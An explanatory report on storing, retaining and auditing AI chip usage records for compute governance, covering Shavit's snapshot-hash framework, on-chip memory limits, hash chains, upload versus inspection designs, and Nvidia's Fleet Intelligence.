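# Storing, keeping and auditing the usage records of AI chips

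## What a chip usage record is and how an audit uses it

A chip usage record is an entry, made by or about an AI chip, that shows how much the chip worked, when, or on what. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for AI work and sold for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Several proposals for regulating AI, within one country or by treaty, would have these chips record their own use so that an auditor could check months later what they did. The auditor might be a regulator, an international body or an accounting-style firm. The operator is the company or state body that runs the chips and has to show that it followed the rules.

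These rules concern large training runs. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in it. A rule could forbid runs above a certain size, or require approval for them. It could also depend on other facts about the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a language model) lists the training data, the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests.

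### Why the evidence has to come from the chips

An observer outside the building can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured.

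Outside measurements can reveal AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty mechanisms, cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detection method against five evasion strategies. The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of supply current with a sensor coil and fitted a model to the current of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including the disguised training. However, it can fail without warning if the operator trains during the recording used to define permitted work.

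The larger limit is that Kimpson's set-up counted all training as prohibited and only idling or inference (running a finished model to answer requests) as permitted. The sensor therefore separates training from other activity, but a rule that allows some training runs and forbids others also needs evidence about which run took place.

The law currently relies mostly on operators' own reports. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a US executive order set reporting thresholds until it was revoked in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that all three depended on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

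### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Take an operator with 100,000 AI chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly an H100's rate in 16-bit arithmetic. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The auditor must detect 10^26 FLOP of forbidden training. In chip-days (one chip working for one day) that comes to:

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 1.16 million chip-days

The whole fleet could finish this in under twelve days. An operator trying to hide it would more likely use about 12,900 chips for 90 days, leaving the other 87,100 free for legitimate work.

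The arithmetic assumes that every chip runs at its full rate all the time, but real chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another. Shavit makes the same simplification and calls it conservative, because slower chips mean that more of them must take part, and each is another place to find evidence. At 40 percent of the full rate, the same run would occupy about 32,000 chips for the 90 days. With newer chips that are three times as fast, 4,300 running at their full rate would be enough.

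The 10^26 FLOP covers only the forbidden part of the training. If the rule limits the size of a training run, a record from before the run crossed the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises detection only of runs that reach twice the limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the 12,900 chips would be the ones used in the second half of a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

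### Counters and snapshots

Proposals use two kinds of record. One is a usage counter, which measures an amount, such as operations done, hours busy or data moved. The H100 already has counters for power, FLOP, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a hostile operator because firmware interfaces give access to them.

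Counters support the method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the auditor verifies the entries, and the operator then argues that too little chip time remains for a violation. Over 90 days the example fleet has 9 million chip-days available, and the forbidden run needs 1.16 million of them, or 13 percent. The run cannot have taken place on those chips if verified jobs explain all but 500,000 chip-days, but it could have if 2 million are unexplained. Verifying the entries is the hard step, since a counter gives the same reading whether the chip was used for climate modelling or for a banned model.

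A weight snapshot is a copy of the part of a model held in a chip's memory at a random moment, and it provides evidence of what the chip was working on. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice, which changes with every training step. Shavit argues that the slice can serve as a fingerprint of the training run because it has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, even after rounding each weight to a single bit, and the run's data, settings and random seed almost entirely determine the actual value. A different run is therefore very unlikely to produce the same slice. The moment has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

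Weights are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the auditor collects a hash of the snapshot instead of the snapshot itself. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which changes if the data change and does not reveal them. The auditor can't judge a run from the hash alone, but it commits the operator to that snapshot. When the auditor later asks for the original, only the true snapshot will give the same code.

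The auditor also needs to know that the record came from the right chip and the right software. Three more terms belong here:

- **Firmware** is the low-level software built into a device. In these designs it takes the snapshots and writes the usage records.
- A **signature** is a cryptographic mark that a chip makes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a record and that nobody has altered it since.
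- **Attestation** is a signed report from the chip on which firmware and software it is running, so that an auditor can compare them with an approved version.

These checks build on one another. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for AI on devices outside data centers, lists the steps for checking its own signed records in order: tracing the signing key back to the manufacturer, checking the signature, comparing the system software with a known-good version, and comparing the hashes of the model and its output. The software check comes before the hash comparison because a matching hash proves little if the operator's own software computed it.

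The H100 has some of the needed protections, including keys fused into it at manufacture and a start-up process that verifies signed firmware. These are not enough against a government, as specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat them. Shavit proposes inspecting chips by hand afterwards, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

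### Shavit's framework

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's 2023 paper or reuses parts of its design. Shavit assumes an opponent who gains from breaking the rule but will break it only while still appearing compliant. The design has three parts.

The first is on the chip. At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the chip, sends a copy of the weights to storage that the operator controls, and computes the hash. It then either saves the hash in non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts.

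At the data center, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the data, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the model. For every hash that an auditor finds, the operator must produce a transcript of the training that led to it. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor picks a few pairs of consecutive copies, has the training between them repeated, and checks whether each result is close enough to the later copy. The retraining happens on a small cluster that both sides trust, and the raw data need not leave that cluster.

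I would not call this part solved, and neither does its literature.

Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge, and researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of the check. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. Three years later, *OVIG* (2026) still describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training environments, and tolerates small numerical differences instead.

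The third part is a chip registry, a list of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Without it, an operator could train on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Shavit thought the list was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023.

Together, these parts leave an operator few ways to cheat undetected. Training on listed chips produces hashes, and a false transcript risks failing the replay. To erase the hashes, the operator would have to tamper with thousands of chips. The auditor needs to find only one of them, so inspecting a random sample is enough, and a formula gives the sample's size. One acknowledged limitation is that firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish training from the other scientific computing that AI chips do. Until it does, some chips must be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the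 operator lets the auditor monitor.

### What has followed, and what is in use

Later designs differ in where the record comes from and how much of it the auditor sees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for detailed logs of an entire run, including weight snapshots. It also allows for a device that checks the rules itself and releases only a claim that its use has complied up to a given date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats on-chip records as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A single false record therefore matters less, though the paper says that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

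Research software can do some of this record-keeping. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that saves intermediate states during training and commits their hashes to the client, who can later choose any portion to verify. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a proof of concept that produces signed, hashed documentation of a training job. Both cover only jobs submitted to the system, so neither would reveal an undeclared run.

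In the newest proposals, from November 2026, the company keeps the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power, with outside auditors verifying the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a database that would record each research job's owner, chip type, time window, chip-hours, code and datasets. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, and argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all chip time, the error would be 540,000 chip-days in a quarter on the example fleet, a little under half of the forbidden run.

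Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip-hours. Nvidia has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Reuters describes as a step against smuggling, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). No government is publicly known to require a usage log on AI chips. Ansari classes tamper-resistant metering on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototypes. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview dated 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, also judges the technical tools not ready to deploy.

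Lawmakers have focused more on where chips are than on what they compute. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is negotiating as part of its annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The passages of the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) contain nothing about recording what the chips compute.

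### One record, from chip to finding

Suppose the operator of the example fleet starts the forbidden run on 12,900 chips, and the firmware of one chip takes a snapshot on day 41. At Shavit's illustrative rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, that chip will take about nine snapshots during the run, and all 12,900 chips together will take about 116,000.

The copy of the weights goes to the operator's storage, and the hash goes into the chip's own memory. That memory is small, so the designers have had to decide how many entries it holds. They have also had to decide whether the chip sends the hash over a network at once or keeps it until an inspector comes. Either way, a copy of the hash should end up in an archive, a long-term store outside the chip. The archive needs someone to run it and rules on who may read it.

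The hash, the snapshot and the transcript must all be kept until an auditor checks them, because a hash is useless without something to compare it to. Transcripts need the most storage. Shavit estimates that a single intermediate copy of a large model could take up terabytes.

Some weeks after the run ends, the auditor draws serial numbers at random from the chip registry, including this chip's. An inspector confirms the serial number, reads the log and examines the chip for tampering. The auditor then has the hash from day 41 and asks the operator for the matching transcript. A true transcript shows the forbidden run, while a forged one should fail the replay if the replay test is good enough. If the operator refuses to provide a transcript, Shavit would treat the refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

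An auditor may find that a chip's record has no entry for day 41. The operator may have erased it, but the memory may also have failed, or a technician may have swapped the board during a repair. A fleet of 100,000 chips will lose some records through such failures and repairs without anyone intending it. The auditor can't infer much from the gap without knowing how many records a fleet of this size normally loses in a quarter.

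## Fitting the records into the chip's memory

An AI chip has very little memory that keeps its contents without power. Designers can store a usage record in one-time fuses or a small rewritable memory on the chip, in flash memory on the circuit board, in the server's management controller, or on the disks of the host computer that gives the chip its work. Storage space increases from the fuses to the disks, but so does the operator's control over the stored data.

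Shavit's design stores the hash in the chip's own memory and the copy of the weights on the host. The logging is still a proposal, but the memories are ordinary components, and their datasheets show how much room a log would have.

### Where a record can sit

A one-time fuse is a bit that a chip can set but never reset. Fuses suit values that must not change, such as a secret key, and counts that may only rise. The chip described in Silicon Labs' *SE Anti-Rollback OTP Bit Consumption* has 65,535 of them to block a return to old firmware. If a chip used one fuse for every hourly record, 65,535 fuses would last seven and a half years.

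A chip's on-die rewritable memory usually holds a few kilobytes. In the microcontroller that Texas Instruments' *Endurance* covers, a single word of this memory withstands more than 500,000 writes. Outsiders can reach the memory only through the chip. This protects the log while the chip works, but if the chip fails, the log is usually lost too.

Flash on the circuit board holds much more. Winbond's *Serial Flash Product Brief* lists parts from 256 KB to 256 MB, and Nvidia's product brief for the PCIe version of the H100 lists 1 MB of memory for the board's start-up software. For a similar part, Microchip's *Features Overview* specifies at least 100,000 erase cycles and more than 20 years of data retention. Because this flash is a separate component, an inspector can often still read it after the AI chip has failed. However, an operator can rewrite the flash by wiring a programming device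 to it. Signatures on the records stop the operator from forging them, but not from deleting them.

The management controller is a small separate computer in the server that administrators use to monitor and restart the machine remotely. It typically has tens of megabytes to a few gigabytes of flash, and it keeps running when the AI chip or the host's operating system fails. The host has terabytes of disk space but is fully under the operator's control. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's chips. Shavit's scheme can still store the weight copies on the host's disks, because a copy is useless to the operator unless it matches the hash on the chip.

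| Place | Typical space | Write limit | Who can alter it | If the AI chip dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses | Up to about 8 KB | Once per bit | Firmware can set bits; nobody can reset them | Usually unreadable |
| Memory on the die | A few KB | About 500,000 writes per word | Firmware | Usually unreadable |
| Flash on the board | 256 KB to 256 MB | About 100,000 erases per block | Firmware, the driver, anyone with a programming device | Readable if the board is intact |
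| Management controller | Tens of MB to a few GB | Thousands of erases or more, depending on the flash | The operator's administrators | Readable |
| Host computer | Terabytes | Rarely a constraint | The operator | Readable |

### What Nvidia boards already store

Nvidia boards keep a permanent log of their health in a memory called the InfoROM. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring tool, describes the InfoROM as a "small, persistent store" of configuration and state data. It holds memory-error counts and "black box" data, including a cumulative running time. The tool also reports a serial number that matches the one printed on the board.

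Some error counts reset each time the driver loads, while others cover the board's whole life. The tool's option to clear the lifetime counts does not work on chips from the Ampere generation onward, including the H100.

The InfoROM also lists repairs to the board's working memory, in which the hardware swaps a failing row of cells for a spare one. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* gives a maximum of 512 repairs on Ampere and later boards, compared with 64 under the older method. When the spare rows in one part of the memory run out, a repair for an uncorrectable error can replace one for a correctable error. According to Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics*, each attempt to record a repair produces a success or failure message. A management controller can read the number of entries without going through the host's operating system.

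A commercial product already keeps lifetime totals and a fixed-length list, and warns when a write fails. An audit also needs independence from the operator, which the product lacks. Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement* describes a procedure for older boards in which the driver, which runs on the host, writes the error counts and addresses to the InfoROM. In Shavit's design, only firmware that the operator can't replace may write the records.

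### The size of a year's records

Suppose each record takes 128 bytes. A 32-byte hash, a 64-byte signature, an 8-byte time and an 8-byte sequence number leave 16 bytes for the firmware version and the type of entry. A meter reading would have usage figures in place of the hash. The space that one chip needs for a year then depends on how often it writes:

- One random snapshot every ten days on average: 36.5 × 128 bytes ≈ 4.7 KB
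- One meter reading an hour: 8,760 × 128 bytes ≈ 1.1 MB
- One meter reading a second: 31.5 million × 128 bytes ≈ 4.0 GB

Snapshot records would fit on almost any board. Hourly readings would fill the H100's 1 MB of start-up flash in less than a year, even if it held nothing else. Readings every second would fill Winbond's largest part in 24 days.

Only the hash stays on the chip, because a full copy of the chip's memory is far larger and would take too long to write to the board's flash. The H100 in Supermicro's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen 5.0 x16 Passive Cooling Graphic Card* has 80 GB of memory, so copies at Shavit's rate could reach 2.9 TB a year for each chip, and the fleet's archive could reach 100,000 times that. Microchip's flash part typically writes 256 bytes in 0.25 milliseconds, or about 1 MB a second. At that speed, a 128-byte record takes a single write of 0.25 milliseconds, while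 an 80 GB copy would take 22 hours. Shavit's firmware freezes the chip during a snapshot, and the other chips in the training run may have to wait for it.

### Replacing entries with totals

A running total replaces many entries with one number. Nvidia boards already keep one, which Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines as the total number of seconds the driver has been loaded. A 32-bit count of seconds takes four bytes and can run for 136 years.

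A single total for the year doesn't show when the chip was used. A chip that worked on the example fleet's forbidden run for 90 days and then stood idle would show the same 90 days of use as a chip that did permitted work about every fourth day. Daily totals are a reasonable compromise, because they take only 47 KB a year and provide the chip-days needed for compute accounting.

If a total is wrong, the auditor also has nothing to recalculate it from. Dell's *GPU NVIDIA H100 L'output NVIDIA-SMI riporta un valore SRAM aggregato correggibile errato*, a support note in Italian, shows an H100 with a lifetime error count of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. A miscalculation produced the figure, and a driver update corrects it. An auditor could tell that a usage total this large was wrong, but might miss a smaller error.

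### Overwriting the oldest entries

The firmware can also use the memory as a ring buffer, writing each new entry over the oldest one once the buffer is full. Nvidia's tool does this in its accounting mode, which keeps statistics on the programs that have run on a chip.

Let the memory hold K records and let the chip write f records a day. Once the memory is full, a record survives until K newer ones have arrived, which takes K/f days. The log therefore reaches back:

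overwriting window in days = K ÷ f

| Memory for the log | Records (K) | Snapshot every ten days | Reading every hour | Reading every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 512 | 14 years | 21 days | 8.5 minutes |
| 1 MB | 8,192 | 224 years | 341 days | 2.3 hours |
| 256 MB | 2,097,152 | Over 50,000 years | 239 years | 24 days |

In practice the window is a little shorter, because flash can't erase single records. Winbond's parts erase at least 4 KB, or 32 records, at a time. A 64 KB log of hourly readings is therefore guaranteed to hold only the latest 480 records, or 20 days, rather than its full 512.

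Designers can also use the formula to find how much memory they need. If the forbidden run lasts 90 days and an inspector may arrive as late as 90 days after it ends, the log has to reach back 180 days. Hourly readings then need 4,320 records, or 553 KB, which is more than half the size of the H100's start-up flash.

The memory needs spare room because snapshots happen at random times. Shavit models them as a Poisson process, in which the number in any period varies around its average. A chip would take 18 snapshots on average in 180 days, but about one chip in a thousand would take more than 32. With room for only 32 entries, roughly 100 chips in the example fleet would unintentionally overwrite evidence from those 180 days. Room for 128 entries takes 16 KB and makes such overwriting practically impossible.

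### Keeping only the end of a hash chain

With a hash chain, the chip can send every entry elsewhere and still detect later changes to the log. For each entry, the firmware computes a new link from the previous link and the entry itself:

new link = hash(previous link, new entry)

The chip keeps only the latest link and the number of entries, which together take about 40 bytes however long the log becomes. The auditor repeats the computation from the first entry and compares the result with the link on the chip. If anyone has changed, removed or reordered an entry, the two will differ.

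The chain can show that an entry is missing but can't restore it. The host should store each link beside its entry so that the auditor can resume the check after a gap. If the chip fails and nobody else has a signed copy of the latest link, the operator can delete the most recent entries and the rest of the log will still look correct.

An operator could copy the whole log before a forbidden run and restore the old copy afterwards. Links and signatures do not prevent this, because everything in the old copy is genuine. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which describes a storage-protection system for cloud computing, gives the example of a cloud operator who looks at sensitive data and then rolls back the audit system to hide the access. The system's defence is a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up. The software stores the counter's value with the data, and if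 the stored value is lower than the counter at the next start, the software suspects a rollback and stops. For a usage log, the counter has to be somewhere the operator can't reset or replace it, preferably on the AI chip.

### Wear

Flash wears out as the firmware erases and rewrites it. Writing can affect a small area, but erasing applies a voltage to all the cells around it, so flash erases whole blocks at a time, as Swissbit's *NAND flash endurance testing* explains. In an overwriting log, each block gets one erase per trip around the ring, and a trip takes K/f days. If a block can take E erases, then:

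life in days = E × K ÷ f

If E is 100,000, a 64 KB log would last for thousands of years with hourly readings, but would wear out in 593 days with a reading every second. At one reading per second, a 1 MB log would last 26 years.

A running total takes almost no space, but it can wear out the memory much faster. If the firmware erased and rewrote the same block every second, 100,000 erases would last 28 hours. The firmware should keep the total in working memory and save it once an hour, so the same number of erases lasts 11 years. It can also write each new value to the next free slot. Texas Instruments gives similar advice for its microcontroller, where writing one word 500,000 times also wears out the words near it.

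Monotonic counters can also be incremented only a limited number of times. Hartono and colleagues list a limit of 1.05 million increments for the counter in SGX, Intel's system for protected software, and between 300,000 and 1.4 million for a TPM, a common security chip. At one increment a second, the SGX counter would last 12 days. The counter in the protected area of eMMC, a type of flash storage, allows about 4.3 billion increments, which would last 136 years at that rate. The counter in the security chip described in Microchip's *Monotonic Counter* stops at 10,000, a limit that hourly records would reach in 14 months.

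Hartono and colleagues reduce the number of increments by batching writes so that one increment covers several. *RouTEE* (2020), a design for a payment network, suggests the same remedy. However, an operator can still roll back a batch that the counter does not yet cover. With hourly batches, up to an hour of readings is at risk.

A car recall shows what can happen when flash memory wears out. Tesla's Model S and Model X had 8 GB of flash rated for about 3,000 erase cycles per block. *EA20003 Close Resume* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the cars used 1.4 cycles per block a day, which would exhaust the memory in five to six years. The touchscreen then failed, along with the rear-view camera display. Tesla confirmed that every unit would eventually fail but disputed that this was a safety defect.

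Tesla recalled 134,951 cars because their memory could wear out. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the company replaced the memory with a 64 GB part and had already added a warning that appears one to six months before the memory wears out. Both remedies would work for a usage log. The log should also have its own memory, because other software sharing the memory could wear it out much sooner than the log would. Even with a record every second, the log would take two years to fill 8 GB once.

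### Interrupted writes, trivial entries and unset clocks

A power cut during a write can leave half a record. It can also leave the log and its counter mismatched, and in CRISP a crash between the two updates prevents the program from restarting. An operator would be unlikely to accept an AI chip that failed to start after every badly timed power cut. The firmware can instead write each record to an empty slot, then add a checksum, a short code for detecting damage. At the next start it discards any record without a valid checksum, accepts a counter that is off by one, and logs the interruption.

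That tolerance would let the operator prevent any snapshot from being saved by cutting the power during each one. The firmware should therefore write a short marker before it starts a snapshot, so that the auditor can see repeated markers with no snapshot after them. A capacitor on the board could also supply power long enough to finish the write, which takes at most 2 milliseconds on Microchip's part.

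Damage to the memory as a whole is harder to repair. According to Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?*, when an InfoROM fails its health check, the driver stops relying on at least some of the contents, and the persistent error records may be affected. A second copy of the log in a different memory, such as the management controller's, would protect against this.

An operator can also erase evidence by filling the memory with trivial entries. Suppose a 512-record ring holds both snapshots and restart messages. An operator who restarted the chip every five minutes would overwrite every snapshot in 43 hours, whereas a ring holding only snapshots would keep each one for 14 years. Giving each type of entry its own space prevents this, and the firmware can replace repeated restart messages with a count. Nvidia's rule for memory repairs, which lets serious entries displace minor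 ones but not the reverse, would also work.

The last problem is keeping accurate time. A chip without a battery may lose the date in a power cut, and an operator who controls the host can supply a false one. Hartono and colleagues assume a trusted source of time exists, and suggest that the protected software get the time from a trusted remote server and keep time locally between checks. This won't work at a site with no outside connection, which is where Shavit considers storage on the chip most useful. At such a site, an inspector could give the chip a signed date at each visit.

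Between those dates, the firmware can number every entry and every restart, and record how long the chip has been running. If entry 4,000 has a signed date of 3 March and entry 4,050 has a signed date of 10 March, the chip wrote the entries between them during that week, whatever its own clock showed.

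## Choosing between continuous upload and collection at inspection

A chip can store its usage records until an inspector reads them, or send them over a network to a server that the auditor trusts. Once a copy is on the server, the operator can't change it by tampering with the chip. But outsiders can tell from the uploads when the operator is busy, and one design lets whoever runs the server stop the chips. A monitoring service from Nvidia is the working system closest to the four designs below.

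Suppose an inspector arrives at the example fleet on day 120, which is 30 days after the 90-day forbidden run ends. One of the 12,900 chips holds the hash from day 41.

### Four ways to deliver a record

With collection at inspection, the chip stores its records in non-volatile memory and sends nothing. The auditor gets the hash on day 120, which is 79 days after the snapshot, and only if the chip is in the inspection sample.

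Acknowledged upload is Shavit's alternative, in which the chip can't continue working until the server has the record:

1. The firmware freezes the chip, hashes the weights and signs the hash.
2. The host computer passes the signed record to the server.
3. The server checks the signature and returns a receipt.
4. The firmware checks the receipt and lets the chip resume.

The receipt needs a signature too, or the operator could cut the chip off from the real server and answer with fake receipts. When messages in both directions are signed, the operator's network can delay or drop them but can't forge them.

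With batched upload, the chip keeps working while it collects its records in memory, then sends them together, for example once a day. If it uploads daily, the hash from day 41 arrives by day 42. Between batches, the chip sends heartbeats, which are short signed messages showing that it is still present and recording.

With hash-first upload, the chip sends each hash immediately but doesn't wait for a receipt. The contents stay with the operator until the auditor asks for them. Shavit's weight copies stay with the operator in any case, partly because of their size. The example fleet takes about 10,000 snapshots a day of up to 80 GB each, so uploading the copies would take up to 74 gigabits per second around the clock, while the signed 128-byte records total only 1.3 MB a day. Hash-first upload handles other records the same way. For example, a chip would send a hash of its hourly meter readings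 and leave the readings with the operator.

| | Collection at inspection | Acknowledged upload | Batches with heartbeats | Hash-first upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the auditor has the record | At the inspection | Within seconds | Within a day | Hash within seconds, contents on request |
| What outsiders learn | Nothing before the inspection | Each record as the chip makes it | Records up to a day old | Chip identity and time of each hash |
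| Isolated data center | Works | Does not work | Needs a courier or one-way link | Needs a courier or one-way link |
| Altering a record afterwards | Possible until the inspection, if the operator defeats the chip's protections | Shows against the server's copy | Shows once the batch has arrived | Shows against the hash, but the operator can lose the contents |
| When a gap shows | At the inspection | Slowly, without heartbeats | After a few missed heartbeats | Slowly for hashes without heartbeats; on request for contents |
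| Network failure | No effect | Stops the chip | Records wait in memory | Hashes wait in memory |

### What an early copy adds

An early hash lets the auditor ask for the matching training transcript sooner. If the operator had two weeks to produce it, the auditor could test the first snapshots of the forbidden run around day 15, with most of the run still to come. With collection, the same test starts after day 120. To partly reduce this delay, Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips on a rolling basis.

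Upload also gives an operator less time to destroy evidence. If records are collected at inspection, the operator has 79 days after day 41 to attack the chip's memory. Immediate upload puts the hash out of the operator's reach within seconds.

Continuous upload doesn't help if the operator broke into the chip before the run began. Someone who has extracted the chip's signing key can send false records that pass every check on the server. Shavit therefore thinks remote reporting may be enough to deter most operators but not a well-resourced one, and keeps physical inspections in the design.

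Even a system based on collection at inspection benefits from occasional remote messages. An operator could train for months on old firmware that keeps no log, then install the logging version shortly before the inspector arrives. Shavit suggests that, to prevent this, chips may have to attest remotely, at an earlier date, that they have the new firmware.

### What the messages reveal

A hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. If a chip is running a publicly available model, an auditor with a copy of that model could identify it by hashing the likely slices. Identical hashes from many chips would also suggest that the chips all serve the same model. The firmware can prevent both by adding a random number to the data before hashing it, and storing that number with the contents.

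The timing of messages also reveals information. If only busy chips take snapshots, the number of hashes shows how busy the fleet is. Idle chips could take snapshots too, which would hide this with little overhead. Hourly meter readings are harder to disguise, since 12,900 chips starting work in the same hour look like a large training run. A competitor would value that information much more on the day than a year later, so there is good reason to send hashes of the readings first and release the readings only for an audit.

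If the operator keeps the contents, it can delete them and blame a disk failure, and the auditor won't notice until it requests them. The auditor should therefore make requests early and at random. The forbidden run produces 12.9 percent of the fleet's snapshots, so if the operator has deleted all the contents from that run, 20 random requests have a 94 percent chance of including at least one that the operator can't fulfil.

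### Heartbeats

Random snapshots are a poor way to tell whether a chip is still recording. At one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 percent of working chips, or 5,000 in the example fleet, will go 30 days without one by chance. A chip that the operator had disconnected would be hard to pick out among them.

An hourly heartbeat reduces that delay to a few hours. A useful heartbeat contains:

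- the chip's serial number and firmware version
- the number of log entries so far
- the latest link of the hash chain
- a random number that the server has just issued
- the chip's signature over all of these

The entry count and the chain link protect records that the chip hasn't sent yet. If the chip fails, the auditor knows how many entries existed at the last heartbeat. The operator can no longer trim the end of the log unnoticed, and if they restore an old copy, its entry count will be lower than the server's.

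The random number shows that the heartbeat is new. Without it, an operator could set the host's clock forward, collect a month of heartbeats in advance and release them one by one while the chip was somewhere else.

If each heartbeat is 160 bytes, the fleet's hourly heartbeats, hourly readings and snapshot hashes total about 690 MB a day. That averages 64 kilobits a second, a little more than a dial-up modem could carry. Bandwidth is therefore a reason to choose collection at inspection only if the operator also wants to upload the weights.

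### Why waiting for a receipt creates an off-switch

Acknowledged upload delays the run very little while the network is working. The forbidden run's 12,900 chips take about 1,290 snapshots a day in total, or one every 67 seconds. If all the chips have to wait a tenth of a second for each receipt, the run loses about two minutes a day.

If the server fails, the next chip to take a snapshot stays frozen while it waits for a receipt, and any chips training in step with it have to wait too. A run on 12,900 chips would therefore stop after about 67 seconds on average, and a job on eight chips after about 30 hours. After a full day without the server, around 9,500 chips in the fleet would have frozen while waiting for their own receipts, not counting those held up by other chips.

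A server that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year, and a large run would lose nearly all of those hours. Faults in the operator's own connection would add to the total. An attacker could cause the same loss by flooding the server with traffic.

The server's owner could also withhold receipts on purpose. This would stop every large training run in the fleet within minutes, whether or not the operator had broken a rule. A regulator might want that power over a domestic company, but a government is unlikely to give it to a rival. Using several servers with different owners would reduce this risk if a receipt from any one of them were enough, because all the owners would have to withhold receipts to stop the runs.

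With a grace period, the chip stores the unacknowledged record, keeps working and stops only if no receipt arrives within a set time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes similar periodic compliance check-ins, where a chip that misses one loses some capabilities but doesn't shut down immediately. For example, the firmware could slow the links between chips. According to Shavit, answering requests with a finished model needs far less communication between chips than training does, so the operator's customers might notice little.

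With a seven-day grace period, ordinary outages have no effect. An owner can still use receipts as an off-switch, but must withhold them for a week before anything happens. Everyone can see the shutdown coming, and the operator has time to appeal or switch to another server.

The length of the grace period depends on what the system is for. The whole example fleet could finish the forbidden run in 11.6 days, so a two-week grace period would let the run end before any restriction applied. In seven days, the fleet could still complete 60 percent of the run. Chips three times as fast could finish it in just under four days, so the grace period would have to shrink with each generation of hardware. If the system only has to produce evidence for a later audit, a longer period does less harm, because the records are still in the chips' memory.

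The firmware should restart the timer only when the server has acknowledged every earlier record. Otherwise an operator could reconnect every six days, send the newest record and leave out the rest. The timer should also count the hours the chip is running, because a chip may lose the date in a power cut. Switching the chip off would then pause the timer, but the chip can't train models while it's off.

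The memory must also be large enough to hold the waiting records. A week of hourly readings takes 21.5 KB, which fits in a 64 KB log.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that resembles batched upload with heartbeats. Its agent, a program on the host computer, collects data about the machine and its chips and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

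The list in Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* includes each chip's serial number, the machine's public and private network addresses, and the driver and firmware versions. It also includes temperature, power, memory errors, traffic between chips, and the share of time that the tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default schedule:

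| Task | Default |
|---|---|
| Send health data and measurements | Every minute |
| Retry a failed transmission | Up to 3 times |
| Update the list of hardware | Every hour |
| Attest the chips | Every 24 hours |
| Keep data on the machine | 24 hours |

Nvidia's server keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. The customer can also change the whole schedule above, leave out the measurements or turn off attestation.

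For attestation, the agent obtains measurements from the chip, which signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when the firmware was built and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so an H100 fleet could use the monitoring but not the attestation.

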